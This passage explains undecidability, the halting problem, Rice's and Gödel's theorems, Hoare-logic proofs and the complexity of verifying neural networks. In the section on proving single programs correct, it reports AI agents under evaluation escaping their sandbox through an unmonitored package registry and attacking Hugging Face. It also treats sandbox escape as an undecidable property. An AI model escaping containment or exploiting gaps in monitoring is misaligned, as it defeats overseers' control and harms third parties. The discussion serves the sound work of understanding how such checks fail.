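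A finite horizon makes the probabilistic problem decidable, because there are only finitely many plans to compare. With five actions and ten steps there are 9,765,625 sequences, which a computer can evaluate quickly. If a test with two possible results follows each action, a plan must specify what to do after every series of results. That gives 1,023 decision points and 5 to the power 1,023 possible plans, which is too many for an algorithm to check one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* analyses the search for plans of limited size and places the variants it studies in complexity classes up to PSPACE. These variants are all decidable, but the hardest may be impractical to solve.

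Planners can also keep the infinite horizon and give later rewards less weight. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and has 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. Rewards after the first hundred steps then add less than 0.0003 in total, so a hundred-step calculation gives the best achievable value to within that margin. Madani and colleagues proved that it is still undecidable whether the exact value exceeds a threshold, but this matters only when the two are extremely close. Their result also rules out a general algorithm for approximating the plain probability of success, where a cure counts the same whenever it comes.

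## What do the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice rule out, and what do they leave possible?

The proofs that access rights and games of Magic are undecidable both show that these systems can simulate a Turing machine. They therefore depend on Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every question about what programs compute, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows from Turing's result in a few lines. These theorems do not rule out proving a particular program correct, although some correct programs have no proof of correctness in the standard theories of mathematics.

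### The halting theorem

Suppose somebody has written a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly answers whether p halts on x. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can itself serve as an input. A programmer could then use H to write a program D, which takes a program p and carries out two steps:

1. Ask H whether p halts when its input is its own text.
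2. If H answers "yes", loop for ever. If H answers "no", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H can exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, D differs from every row at the entry on the diagonal.

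The halting question is still semidecidable, because running the program confirms every "yes", but no procedure confirms every "no". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe this asymmetry in terms of evidence. A halting run is a finite record that anyone can check, but no kind of checkable finite record exists for exactly those programs that run for ever. If one did, searching for it would confirm every "no", and the halting question would be decidable.

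The argument also shows where a given tool will fail. If a real tool is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer, we can build D from it, adding an instruction to loop if the tool stops without an answer. Either answer about whether D halts on its own text would be wrong, so the tool gives none, and D runs for ever on that input. Anyone who knows that the tool is never wrong can work out that D runs for ever, even though the tool cannot output that answer.

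### From halting to Rice's theorem

A semantic property concerns what a program computes, meaning which inputs it produces an output for and what those outputs are. It is trivial if all programs have it or none do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

The triage adviser illustrates the proof. Suppose a checker could determine, for every triage program, whether it ever returns "routine" for a patient with a temperature of at least 39 degrees. For any program p and input x, we can write a new triage program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then returns "routine" for every patient. If p halts on x, the new program returns "routine" for patients at 39 degrees or above. If p doesn't halt, the new program never returns anything. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether p halts on x. No algorithm can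 do this for every p and x, so the checker can't exist.

The general proof is hardly longer, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces it in an appendix. The new program ends by imitating some program that has the property in question, instead of with "return 'routine' for everybody". The proof assumes that a program that never answers lacks the property. If such a program has it, the same argument applies to the opposite property. The theorem covers even very simple tasks. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it adds 1 to a number, an example given in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025).

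Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length. Nor does it apply to every property of a run. Whether a program finishes within a thousand steps on a given input is decidable, because a computer can run it for that many steps and check. Some other properties of runs are undecidable for much the same reason as semantic ones. Kang and Kim consider whether a program ever escapes from a sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. They use the construction above and assume that some program Q escapes, and that simulating another machine before starting Q neither causes an escape nor prevents Q's.

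Considering only programs that always halt doesn't help much. Suppose a triage program numbers its patients and, for patient n, runs a program p on input x for n steps. If p has halted by then, the triage program gives the wrong answer; otherwise it gives the right one. Every patient gets an answer in finite time, but whether any patient ever gets a wrong one depends on whether p halts on x.

### Gödel's theorems

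By Gödel's first theorem, a consistent theory T is incomplete if an algorithm can list its axioms and T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce any finite computation step by step.

All three conditions are necessary. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so it is trivially complete. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is a complete theory, but no algorithm can list them. Presburger's arithmetic is consistent and complete and has axioms that an algorithm can list, but it can't describe arbitrary computations.

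A slightly weaker version follows directly from the halting theorem. Suppose T is complete and proves nothing false about halting. Then we could find out whether p halts on x by listing the proofs of T until one of them proves "p halts on x" or "p does not halt on x". One of these must turn up because T is complete, and it will be true. This procedure would decide the halting question, which is impossible, so T can't be complete.

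John Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency alone is enough for incompleteness, and a diagonal argument proves this version too. Let E be a program that takes a program p and searches the proofs of T for a proof or a refutation of the statement "p returns 0 when its input is its own text". E returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a refutation. Suppose E runs on its own text. If it returns 1, T proves that E returns 0. But T can also reproduce the run and prove that E returns 1, so T is inconsistent. If E returns 0, T refutes the statement that E returns 0, but can also prove it by reproducing the run, so T is again inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the search never ends, and T neither proves nor refutes "E returns 0 when its input is its own text".

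When a program halts, T can prove it by reproducing the run, so the truths about halting that T can't prove all concern programs that run forever. Kang and Kim also use T's ability to reproduce finite runs to show that a safety proof in T is correct as long as T is consistent. If T proved a program safe but some input made the program misbehave after s steps, T could also prove the program unsafe by reproducing those s steps, and T would be inconsistent.

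Gödel's second theorem needs a little more arithmetic, including ordinary proofs by induction. It states that such a theory, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The program E explains why. T is strong enough to carry out the argument about E, so it proves "if T is consistent, E never returns 0 on its own text". If T also proved "T is consistent", it would refute the statement that E returns 0. E would then find this refutation or a proof of the statement, and either result makes T inconsistent. (Löb's theorem, a generalisation, limits what a theory can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.)

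Kang and Kim point out that every theory people use for safety proofs, including the logic of the proof assistant Lean, contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply. The consistency of Lean's logic can be proved only in a theory that is stronger in some respect, so confidence in it has to come partly from other evidence, such as long use without a contradiction.

### What a verifier has to give up

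A verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish would decide the property it checks. By Rice's theorem, no such verifier can exist for a non-trivial semantic property if it must handle all programs. Every working method for checking such a property therefore lacks at least one of these three guarantees or covers only some programs.

| Method | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
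| Type system | gives each expression a type, such as "number" or "text", and rejects mismatches | completeness: it rejects some harmless programs |
| Abstract interpretation | follows ranges of values through the program instead of exact values | completeness: it raises some false alarms |
| Bounded search | runs the program on a limited number of inputs for a limited time | soundness, if it approves every program in which it finds no fault |
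| Proof search | tries possible proofs until one works | termination, and some safe programs that have no proof |
| Restricted language | admits only programs from a class that an algorithm can analyse | generality |

A type checker would typically reject the expression "if 2 + 2 = 4 then 5 else 'five'" where the program needs a number, because one of the branches is text. The expression always produces 5, but the type checker does not evaluate the condition. Programmers accept such rejections because they can usually rewrite the code and because the check finishes quickly.

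**Abstract interpretation** can be wrong in a similar way. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and a program divides by 1 + x − x, which is always 1. An analyser that tracks only ranges puts 1 + x between 1 and 11, subtracts a number between 0 and 10, and gets a divisor between −9 and 11. Since that range includes 0, the analyser reports a possible division by zero. A range may also grow on every pass through a loop, so after a while the analyser replaces it with a much wider one, perhaps "any number". This makes the analysis finish but produces more false alarms.

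A **bounded search** can find faults in a program but can't prove that there are none. Kang and Kim prove this for a search in which an AI model proposes inputs and a program tests them. If safety is undecidable for the class of programs being searched, then a search with any computable stopping rule misses faults in infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed faults in only finitely many, a programmer could list those programs as exceptions and would then have an algorithm that decides safety. A better model finds more faults within a given budget, but a search that finds none still doesn't prove the program safe.

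Under the theorem, engineers can choose any two of soundness, completeness and termination for some properties but not for others. An unlimited search through inputs and running times is sound and complete for the property "some input triggers a fault in this program", though it may never terminate. For the property "no input triggers a fault in this program", no verifier is both sound and complete, even if it is allowed to run for ever on unsafe programs. If one existed, alternating between it and the search for faults would decide whether any program is safe, which the theorem rules out. Every sound verifier of safety therefore misses some safe programs, no matter how long it runs.

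A **restricted language**, such as Cedar, avoids this limit by restricting which programs can be written. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, likewise concludes that a verifier can be complete within a well-defined domain but not for arbitrary properties. The paper includes empirical claims and matters of taste among these properties. A verifier fails on empirical claims because their truth depends on the world, and on matters of taste because there is no truth to check, so neither failure results from Rice's theorem.

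### Proving one program correct

Rice's theorem implies that every proposed verifier fails on some program, but not that they all fail on the same one. An engineer usually needs a proof for only one program, and can often choose how to write that program.

Turing himself worked on such proofs. In 1949, thirteen years after his theorem, he gave a talk on how to check a large program. According to *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019), he proposed that the programmer supply assertions that a checker can test one by one and that together imply the whole program is correct. He also asked for a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the program stops. His example was a program that computes factorials by repeated addition.

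Tony Hoare turned this idea into a formal logic in 1969. His first example divides x by y, both non-negative whole numbers, and finds the quotient q and the remainder r:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, while q goes from 0 to 3. At every stage 17 = r + 5q. A proof for all inputs uses the same relation, x = r + y·q, as an invariant, which is a statement that stays true throughout the loop:

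- **At the start**, r = x and q = 0, so r + y·q = x.
- **Each pass** preserves the relation, because (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q.
- **At the end**, the loop has stopped because r < y. Since x = r + y·q still holds, q is the quotient and r the remainder.

These three steps cover infinitely many inputs because each concerns a single moment in the run and holds for any values of the variables.

So far the proof shows only partial correctness. It still holds if y = 0, even though the loop then subtracts 0 forever and returns nothing. To prove total correctness, Apt and Olderog require y > 0 and add r ≥ 0 to the invariant. The remainder r then falls on every pass and can't go below 0, so the loop must stop.

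No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every correct program, but a programmer who knows why a loop works often has the invariant in mind, at least roughly. Kang and Kim therefore recommend that engineers design a system together with its safety proof, instead of looking for a proof after building it.

An engineer can sometimes guarantee a property without understanding the program. For example, a filter can take the answers of any triage program, even a large neural network, and change "routine" to "urgent" whenever the patient's temperature is at least 39. The combined program never returns "routine" for such a patient, and the proof takes one line. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because the filter makes the property true without the engineer having to determine whether the original program had it. Returning "urgent" when a time limit expires would also guarantee an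 answer.

The guarantee holds only if every answer passes through the filter. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their sandbox and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents got out through a package registry, a software source with limited internet access. According to Kang and Kim, the sandbox's monitor did not control that path. With a sandbox, engineers therefore have to check whether the monitor covers every way out, instead of whether the program itself is safe. They can check this directly if the ways out are few and they can list them all, but the list also has to match the system they actually run.

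### Where Hoare's logic is incomplete

Hoare's logic uses statements of the form {P} S {Q}, which mean that if P is true before the program S runs, and S halts, then Q is true afterwards. It has one axiom or rule for each construct of the programming language. The rule for loops, for example, lets us infer that a whole loop preserves an invariant if one pass does. Hoare's proof of the division program has twelve lines when written out in full. Ten apply rules about programs, and the other two are facts of arithmetic: x = x + y·0, and the identity behind the second step of the proof above.

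Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, asked whether such rules are enough to prove every true statement about simple programs with assignments, conditions, loops and non-recursive procedures. In one sense they can't be. The statement {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never halts, whatever its starting values, because a program that halted would have to make "false" true. If the logic, together with some listable set of axioms for arithmetic, proved every true statement of this form, then listing its proofs would eventually identify every program that never halts, which is impossible.

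Cook then proved that Hoare's rules about programs are not the source of this incompleteness. If the prover may use every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, and the language of the statements can describe which values the variables can have after a program has run, then Hoare's rules prove every true statement {P} S {Q} about these programs. Logicians call this relative completeness.

The hard part of the proof is showing that each loop has an invariant that the language can express. Cook uses the statement "these values can arise from a permitted starting state after some number of passes". This statement is true at the start, each pass preserves it, and it implies whatever is true when the loop ends. Arithmetic with addition and multiplication can express this invariant because it can encode a whole run of a program as a single number.

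Being able to express the invariants is a separate requirement from knowing which statements are true. An algorithm can decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, so no oracle is needed. But Cook showed that this language can't express all the invariants, and that the logic built on it is still incomplete. The division program illustrates the problem, because its invariant contains the product y·q, and Presburger's language can't multiply two variables.

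The oracle in Cook's theorem is a theoretical device. No algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic, so nobody can build a prover from the theorem. Winskel explains in *Completeness of the Hoare rules* that the incompleteness of Hoare's rules comes from the language of the assertions. Even in a simple example from Apt and Olderog, {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}, the program rules reduce the claim to 0 ≠ 1 but can't prove that on their own. For an engineer, Cook's theorem means that when a proof about a simple and correct program fails, the proof needs an invariant or a fact about numbers rather than new rules about loops.

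The theorem doesn't extend to every programming language. Edmund Clarke showed in the 1970s that certain combinations of features, including recursive procedures that take other procedures as inputs, rule out any relatively complete logic of this kind.

### Safe programs without a proof

So far, every unprovable case has involved a method that must handle all programs. But a single program can also be correct even though a given theory cannot prove that it is.

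Most mathematicians accept the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) as a foundation for nearly all of mathematics. Suppose a triage program numbers its patients and, before assessing patient n, checks the first n proofs in a list of all proofs in ZF. If none proves 0 = 1, the program applies the repaired triage rules. If one does, it returns "routine" whatever the patient's temperature. The program finishes for every patient. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, it also gives the right answer every time.

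ZF can't prove that, however. If ZF contained a contradiction, the program would eventually find it and return "routine" for every feverish patient from then on. A proof that the program is always right would therefore also prove that ZF is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A theory that adds the axiom "ZF is consistent" can easily prove the program correct, but it can't prove the correctness of a similar program that searches for contradictions in the larger theory.

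Researchers use the number of states in a Turing machine to measure how complicated a program must be before this can happen. Each state is a row in the machine's table of instructions, which lists what to write, where to move and which state to enter next for each symbol the machine may read. The machines considered here use two symbols and start on a blank tape. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents the first explicit example of reasonable size, with 7,910 states. The machine looks for a counterexample to a statement devised by the logician Harvey Friedman. Friedman has said that a theory stronger than ZF can't prove the statement, but he has not published a proof of that claim.

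Later machines search for a contradiction directly. They list all proofs in ZF and halt if one of them proves 0 = 1. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Stefan O'Rear reduced the number of states to 748 by the end of May 2016, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four new machines cut the record to 215 states. ChatGPT helped to find two of them. For the last three, Claude helped to write formal proofs that the proof assistant Rocq can check. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the current record holder, whose table has 430 entries, two for each state. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does. ZF also can't prove that the machine halts, unless ZF proves false statements about halting.

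ZF can settle whether any given machine with up to five states halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports a proof for the five-state machines that the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) has checked. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that a five-state machine can take before halting. Anyone who knows this number can find out whether a five-state machine halts by running it for that many steps. The smallest machine that ZF can't settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asks whether there is a 20-state machine that ZF can't settle, and he has conjectured that there is.

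Stronger axioms raise the limit on what can be proved but don't remove it. BusyBeaverWiki lists a Turing machine with 493 states that can't be proved either to halt or to run forever, even in set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets.

ZF may still be able to settle whether a small machine halts, even if nobody has yet done so. Any claim that all whole numbers pass some mechanical test can be turned into a halting question by having a machine test the numbers in order and halt at the first failure. In 2016 Aaronson announced, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, a machine with 4,888 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Later work reduced the machine to 25 states. Its size shows how briefly the conjecture can be stated, but not whether the conjecture has a proof.

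The same construction works for physical models. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) starts from a Turing machine that searches for contradictions in set theory and translates it into a set of square tiles with matching rules. The tiles can cover the whole plane if and only if the machine never halts. The paper then describes particles on a grid whose interactions can all reach their lowest energy at once if and only if such a tiling exists. If set theory is consistent, the interactions can do so, but set theory can't prove it. The question is still decidable in the trivial sense that any question with a single instance is.

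All these examples except Goldbach's conjecture contain a hidden search for contradictions or something equivalent. An engineer who found such a search in a medical program would presumably delete it. When an attempt to prove ordinary software correct fails, the cause is more likely to be a fault in the program, a missing invariant or a solver that ran out of time.

### Goodstein sequences

Some unprovable statements don't mention proofs or contradictions. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, so that 4 becomes 2². The next number comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1. The one after that comes from writing the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 again, and so on until the sequence reaches 0.

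The Goodstein sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an extremely long time, reaching 0 only after more than 10^100,000,000 steps. Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number, so a program that computes it and stops at 0 halts on every input.

The proof resembles the argument that the division loop stops, in that it finds a quantity that falls at every step. Here the quantity is an infinite ordinal, a kind of number that continues the counting sequence beyond all finite numbers. Replace the current base by ω, the first infinite ordinal. The sequence from 4 then gives:

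- 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω.
- 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.
- 60 = 2·5² + 2·5 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2.

Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces both. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so the numbers eventually reach 0, although they grow enormously on the way.

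In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, can't prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove the result for any particular starting number, at least in principle, by working through the sequence, but it can't prove it for all starting numbers at once. ZF can, because it has a theory of infinite ordinals. Whether a verifier can prove that this program terminates therefore depends on its axioms, and a verifier limited to Peano arithmetic couldn't approve the program.

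### Real machines are finite

One reply to these results is that real computers have limited memory, whereas a Turing machine has an unlimited tape. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n different states. Without outside input or randomness, it must therefore halt or repeat a state within 2^n steps, and if it repeats a state, it will run for ever. Inputs complicate the check, but the number of states is still finite, so it is always decidable whether the machine can reach a bad state.

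The reply is correct, and it also applies to Gödel's theorems. If a finite machine can never reach a bad state, a list of all the states it can reach proves this, and even a weak theory of arithmetic can verify the list. On a real computer, the triage program that looks for contradictions would run out of memory, and a theory could prove what happens then.

Listing the states is impractical, however. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so it has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had checked a billion billion states per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 by now. Kang and Kim conclude that, for someone defending a real system, this many states is practically the same as infinitely many.

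No algorithm can always predict whether a program will halt within t steps much faster than by running it for t steps. This follows from a version of the diagonal argument with a time limit. For finite machines, the halting problem that Turing proved undecidable in general becomes decidable, but the time needed to solve it depends heavily on the program.

A large number of states is an obstacle only to methods that check them one at a time. If x and y are 64-bit numbers, the division program has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. The invariant x = r + y·q covers all of them as easily as it covers infinitely many. Because memory is limited, we must also check that no number grows too large to store. For y > 0, neither r nor q exceeds x, so the proof also holds on a real 64-bit computer.

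## What can be proved about the decisions of a neural network?

Hoare could prove his division program correct because he knew why its loop works. Nobody understands a trained neural network that well, but for a large class of networks an algorithm can still decide exact questions about all possible inputs. The main limits are running time and the need to state the question in a formal language.

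The simplest networks, called feed-forward networks, pass numbers through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, after which the weights stay fixed. A feed-forward network has no loops, so it always returns an answer after a fixed number of steps. It can't run arbitrary programs, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

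### Properties with a precise definition

A network that classifies inputs usually computes a score for each category and picks the highest. Suppose a hospital replaces its triage rules with a network that takes a patient's age and temperature and scores "urgent" and "routine". A verifier can check whether "urgent" has the higher score for every age from 0 to 120 and every temperature from 39 to 45. This is a limit on the network's outputs. The lecture notes by Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, give exact definitions of several other properties:

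- **Robustness**: for every input x in a chosen set R, the network puts x and every input within a distance ε of x in the same category.
- **Ignoring a protected attribute**: if two loan applicants differ only in protected attributes, such as gender or ethnicity, the network makes the same decision about both.
- **Equivalence**: two networks choose the same category for every input in R, so an engineer can safely replace a large network with a smaller one.

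"The network recognises a dog" has no formal definition, because nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly those arrays of pixel values that show a dog. Robustness avoids this problem because it only compares the network's answers with each other, so a network that calls every picture a cat is perfectly robust. Similarly, a lender's network that refuses every applicant meets a requirement to ignore protected attributes.

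The set R has to be limited, because no useful classifier is robust at every input. If a network gives different answers to two inputs, one can gradually change the first input into the second, and at some point a tiny change will switch the answer. Researchers usually check robustness around particular test images, and a proof about those images doesn't cover new ones. A network can also satisfy the definition for protected attributes and still rely on a postcode that is closely correlated with ethnicity.

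Sometimes a second network can stand in for the missing definition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test in which one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate is always close to the chosen distance. Such a proof covers only images that the first network can generate.

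Another test in the competition concerns sentences, including medical questions put to chatbots. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways without changing its meaning, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all these points. A verifier must then determine whether a classifier puts every point in the box in the right category. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases and found violations in 662. But a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may lie outside it, so neither a proof nor a violation shows exactly how the classifier handles language.

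### Why questions about ReLU networks are decidable

For a ReLU unit with sum z and output y, either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Both cases are linear, and z is a linear expression in the outputs of the previous layer. A program can therefore translate the whole network into a formula of linear arithmetic with one "or" for each unit. It then adds constraints that describe the permitted inputs, along with the negation of the desired property. As in the gap check for the triage rules, a solution to the formula is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

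Bollig shows that more complicated questions are decidable too, such as whether every possible output value has some input that produces it. The proof represents each real number as an endless string of binary digits. A machine with finitely many states can check an addition digit by digit, because it only has to keep track of the carry. More complex machines of this kind can check whole formulas, and an algorithm can determine whether such a machine accepts at least one input.

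A simpler method for finding counterexamples is to try every combination of cases. Within one combination everything is linear, so linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can check it for a counterexample in polynomial time. But a network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. The difficulty comes from the bends in the units' response, since a network without ReLU or a similar function would have only one combination.

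In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that produces a specified kind of output. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later fixed flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

The proof of hardness builds networks that encode a logical puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "X or Y or Z" then corresponds to

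1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z),

which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. For a negated variable, 1 − x takes the place of x. The network adds up these values, so for k clauses the total is k exactly when all of them are true. Because the inputs could also be fractions, the network has a further output for each variable, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes the total k and all the further outputs 0.

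A verifier that settled every such question in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time. Running the network on a counterexample is enough to confirm it, but because the problem is NP-complete, there may be no short proof that a property holds. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and many networks are much easier to verify.

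### A worked example

Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise the first term is 0 and the total is x₂.

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that the output is at most 1. The cheapest method, interval bounds, calculates a range for each term:

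- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1.
- x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(x₂).
- −x₂ lies between −1 and 0, so ReLU(−x₂) is 0.

The output is therefore at most 2. This is true but doesn't prove the property, because the method doesn't account for the fact that x₂ can't be both small in the first term and large in the second.

Many modern tools use linear bounds, which preserve some of that connection. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, the output is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This bound is at most 1.5, which is better but still too high.

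The proof has two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first term is x₁ − x₂, so the output simplifies to x₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first term is 0 and the output is x₂, which is also at most 1. Without simplifying the output to x₁, intervals alone would still give a bound of 2 in the first case, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ can each be as large as 1.

Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, because they can fail to approve a network that satisfies the property. For ReLU networks, a verifier is both sound and complete if it keeps splitting the problem until every unit is fixed as active or inactive, and solves each remaining linear problem exactly. Practical tools use a strategy called branch and bound, in which they calculate bounds first and split only if the bounds are too loose. If time runs out, they return "unknown".

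Bounds also reduce the number of splits. In the example, x₂ is never negative, so the second and third units each have only one possible case, and the verifier has to consider two combinations instead of eight. The difficulty of verification depends largely on how many units can switch between cases. The competition includes a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network so that more units can switch while the network still computes the same function. The rewritten network is harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on the network's structure as well as on the function it computes.

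### Sigmoid units and a problem of Tarski's

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The sigmoid function σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z) rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and has no linear pieces. A formula for a sigmoid unit must include the exponential function, for example y(1 + e^z) = e^z.

Tarski proved that real arithmetic is decidable and asked whether it remains so when the exponential function is added. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Tarski's question was still open in April 2026, when Bollig published the lecture notes.

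An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also decide questions about sigmoid networks. Bollig presents a proof of the converse for specifications that may refer to networks with ReLU, sigmoid, the similar function tanh, and a logarithmic version of ReLU, η(z) = ln(1 + max(0, z)). For any r between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + η(r) = ln r,

so these networks can express logarithms. Reading a logarithm backwards gives the exponential function, and multiplication of positive numbers follows from x·y = e^(ln x + ln y). An algorithm that could settle every such specification would therefore solve Tarski's problem.

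The open problem matters less if each input has a fixed range and a small margin is acceptable. A verifier can cut the range of inputs into ever smaller boxes and calculate bounds on the output for each. If the largest output is below the required limit, the bounds will eventually be tight enough to prove it. If it is above the limit, testing enough points will eventually find a violation. The method may run for ever only if the largest output equals the limit exactly. This happens with the network in the worked example, whose largest output is exactly 1. Simple intervals on squares with sides of 0.01 prove that its output is at most 1.01, but even smaller squares can't prove that it is at most 1. Splitting on the ReLU cases did prove this, but a sigmoid unit has no such cases to split on.

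### Networks that process sequences

Networks for text and other sequences can accept inputs of any length, so they can behave much more like programs. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether some input makes a network produce a given output. The difficulty depends largely on how precisely the network stores numbers and how long its inputs may be.

| Network | Assumptions | Difficulty | Meaning |
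|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, ReLU | exact arithmetic | NP-complete | A suitable input is quick to confirm, but no known method always finds one quickly. |
| Feed-forward, sigmoid and related functions | exact arithmetic | open in general | Nobody has proved that a general algorithm exists, or that none does. |
| Recurrent | exact arithmetic, any input length | undecidable | No algorithm answers every case. |
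| Recurrent | fixed number of bits | decidable | The network has finitely many states, though perhaps far too many to search. |
| State-space | unlimited precision, or precision that grows slowly with input length | undecidable | No algorithm answers every case. |
| State-space | limited input length | NP-complete | As for ReLU networks. |
| State-space, diagonal | fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the search may take exponential time. |
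| Transformer | unique hard attention, or fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete | The search may need exponential memory, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists. |
| Transformer | softmax attention, unlimited precision | undecidable | No algorithm answers every case. |

A **recurrent network** reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, between items. Bollig proves undecidability with the same mathematics used to prove that planning without observations is undecidable. The network's state holds the probabilities, and each input letter, like an action in planning, multiplies them by a matrix.

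The network has only one matrix of weights for its state, so the construction combines the matrices for all letters into one and gives each letter its own copy of the states. When a letter arrives, the network subtracts 1 from every probability in the other letters' copies. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the results are at most 0 and ReLU sets them to 0. The remaining values are the result of multiplying by the arriving letter's matrix.

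The construction requires exact arithmetic on numbers with no limit on their digits. If each number has only k bits and the state contains D numbers, the network has at most 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. It is then a finite automaton, and an algorithm can search all its states.

**State-space models** also carry a state along the sequence but update it with a linear formula. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) uses one to check a supposed record of a two-counter machine's run. Such a machine can compute anything a Turing machine can. The model tracks the counters by adding and subtracting 1, and accepts the record only if every step is valid and the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every machine whether such a record exists,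 so none can tell for every state-space model whether it accepts at least one input. The proof still works if the model's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, presumably because a counter can't exceed n after n steps and so needs only about log₂ n bits.

Alsmann and Lange show that limiting either the input length or the number of bits makes the problem decidable. With a limit on length, the problem is NP-complete if a limit of a million adds a million units to the problem's size. If it adds only the seven digits of "1,000,000", the problem is PSPACE-hard for diagonal models, which update each number in the state separately. With a fixed number of bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete for diagonal models. For models that apply the same matrix at every step, it is NP-hard and in PSPACE.

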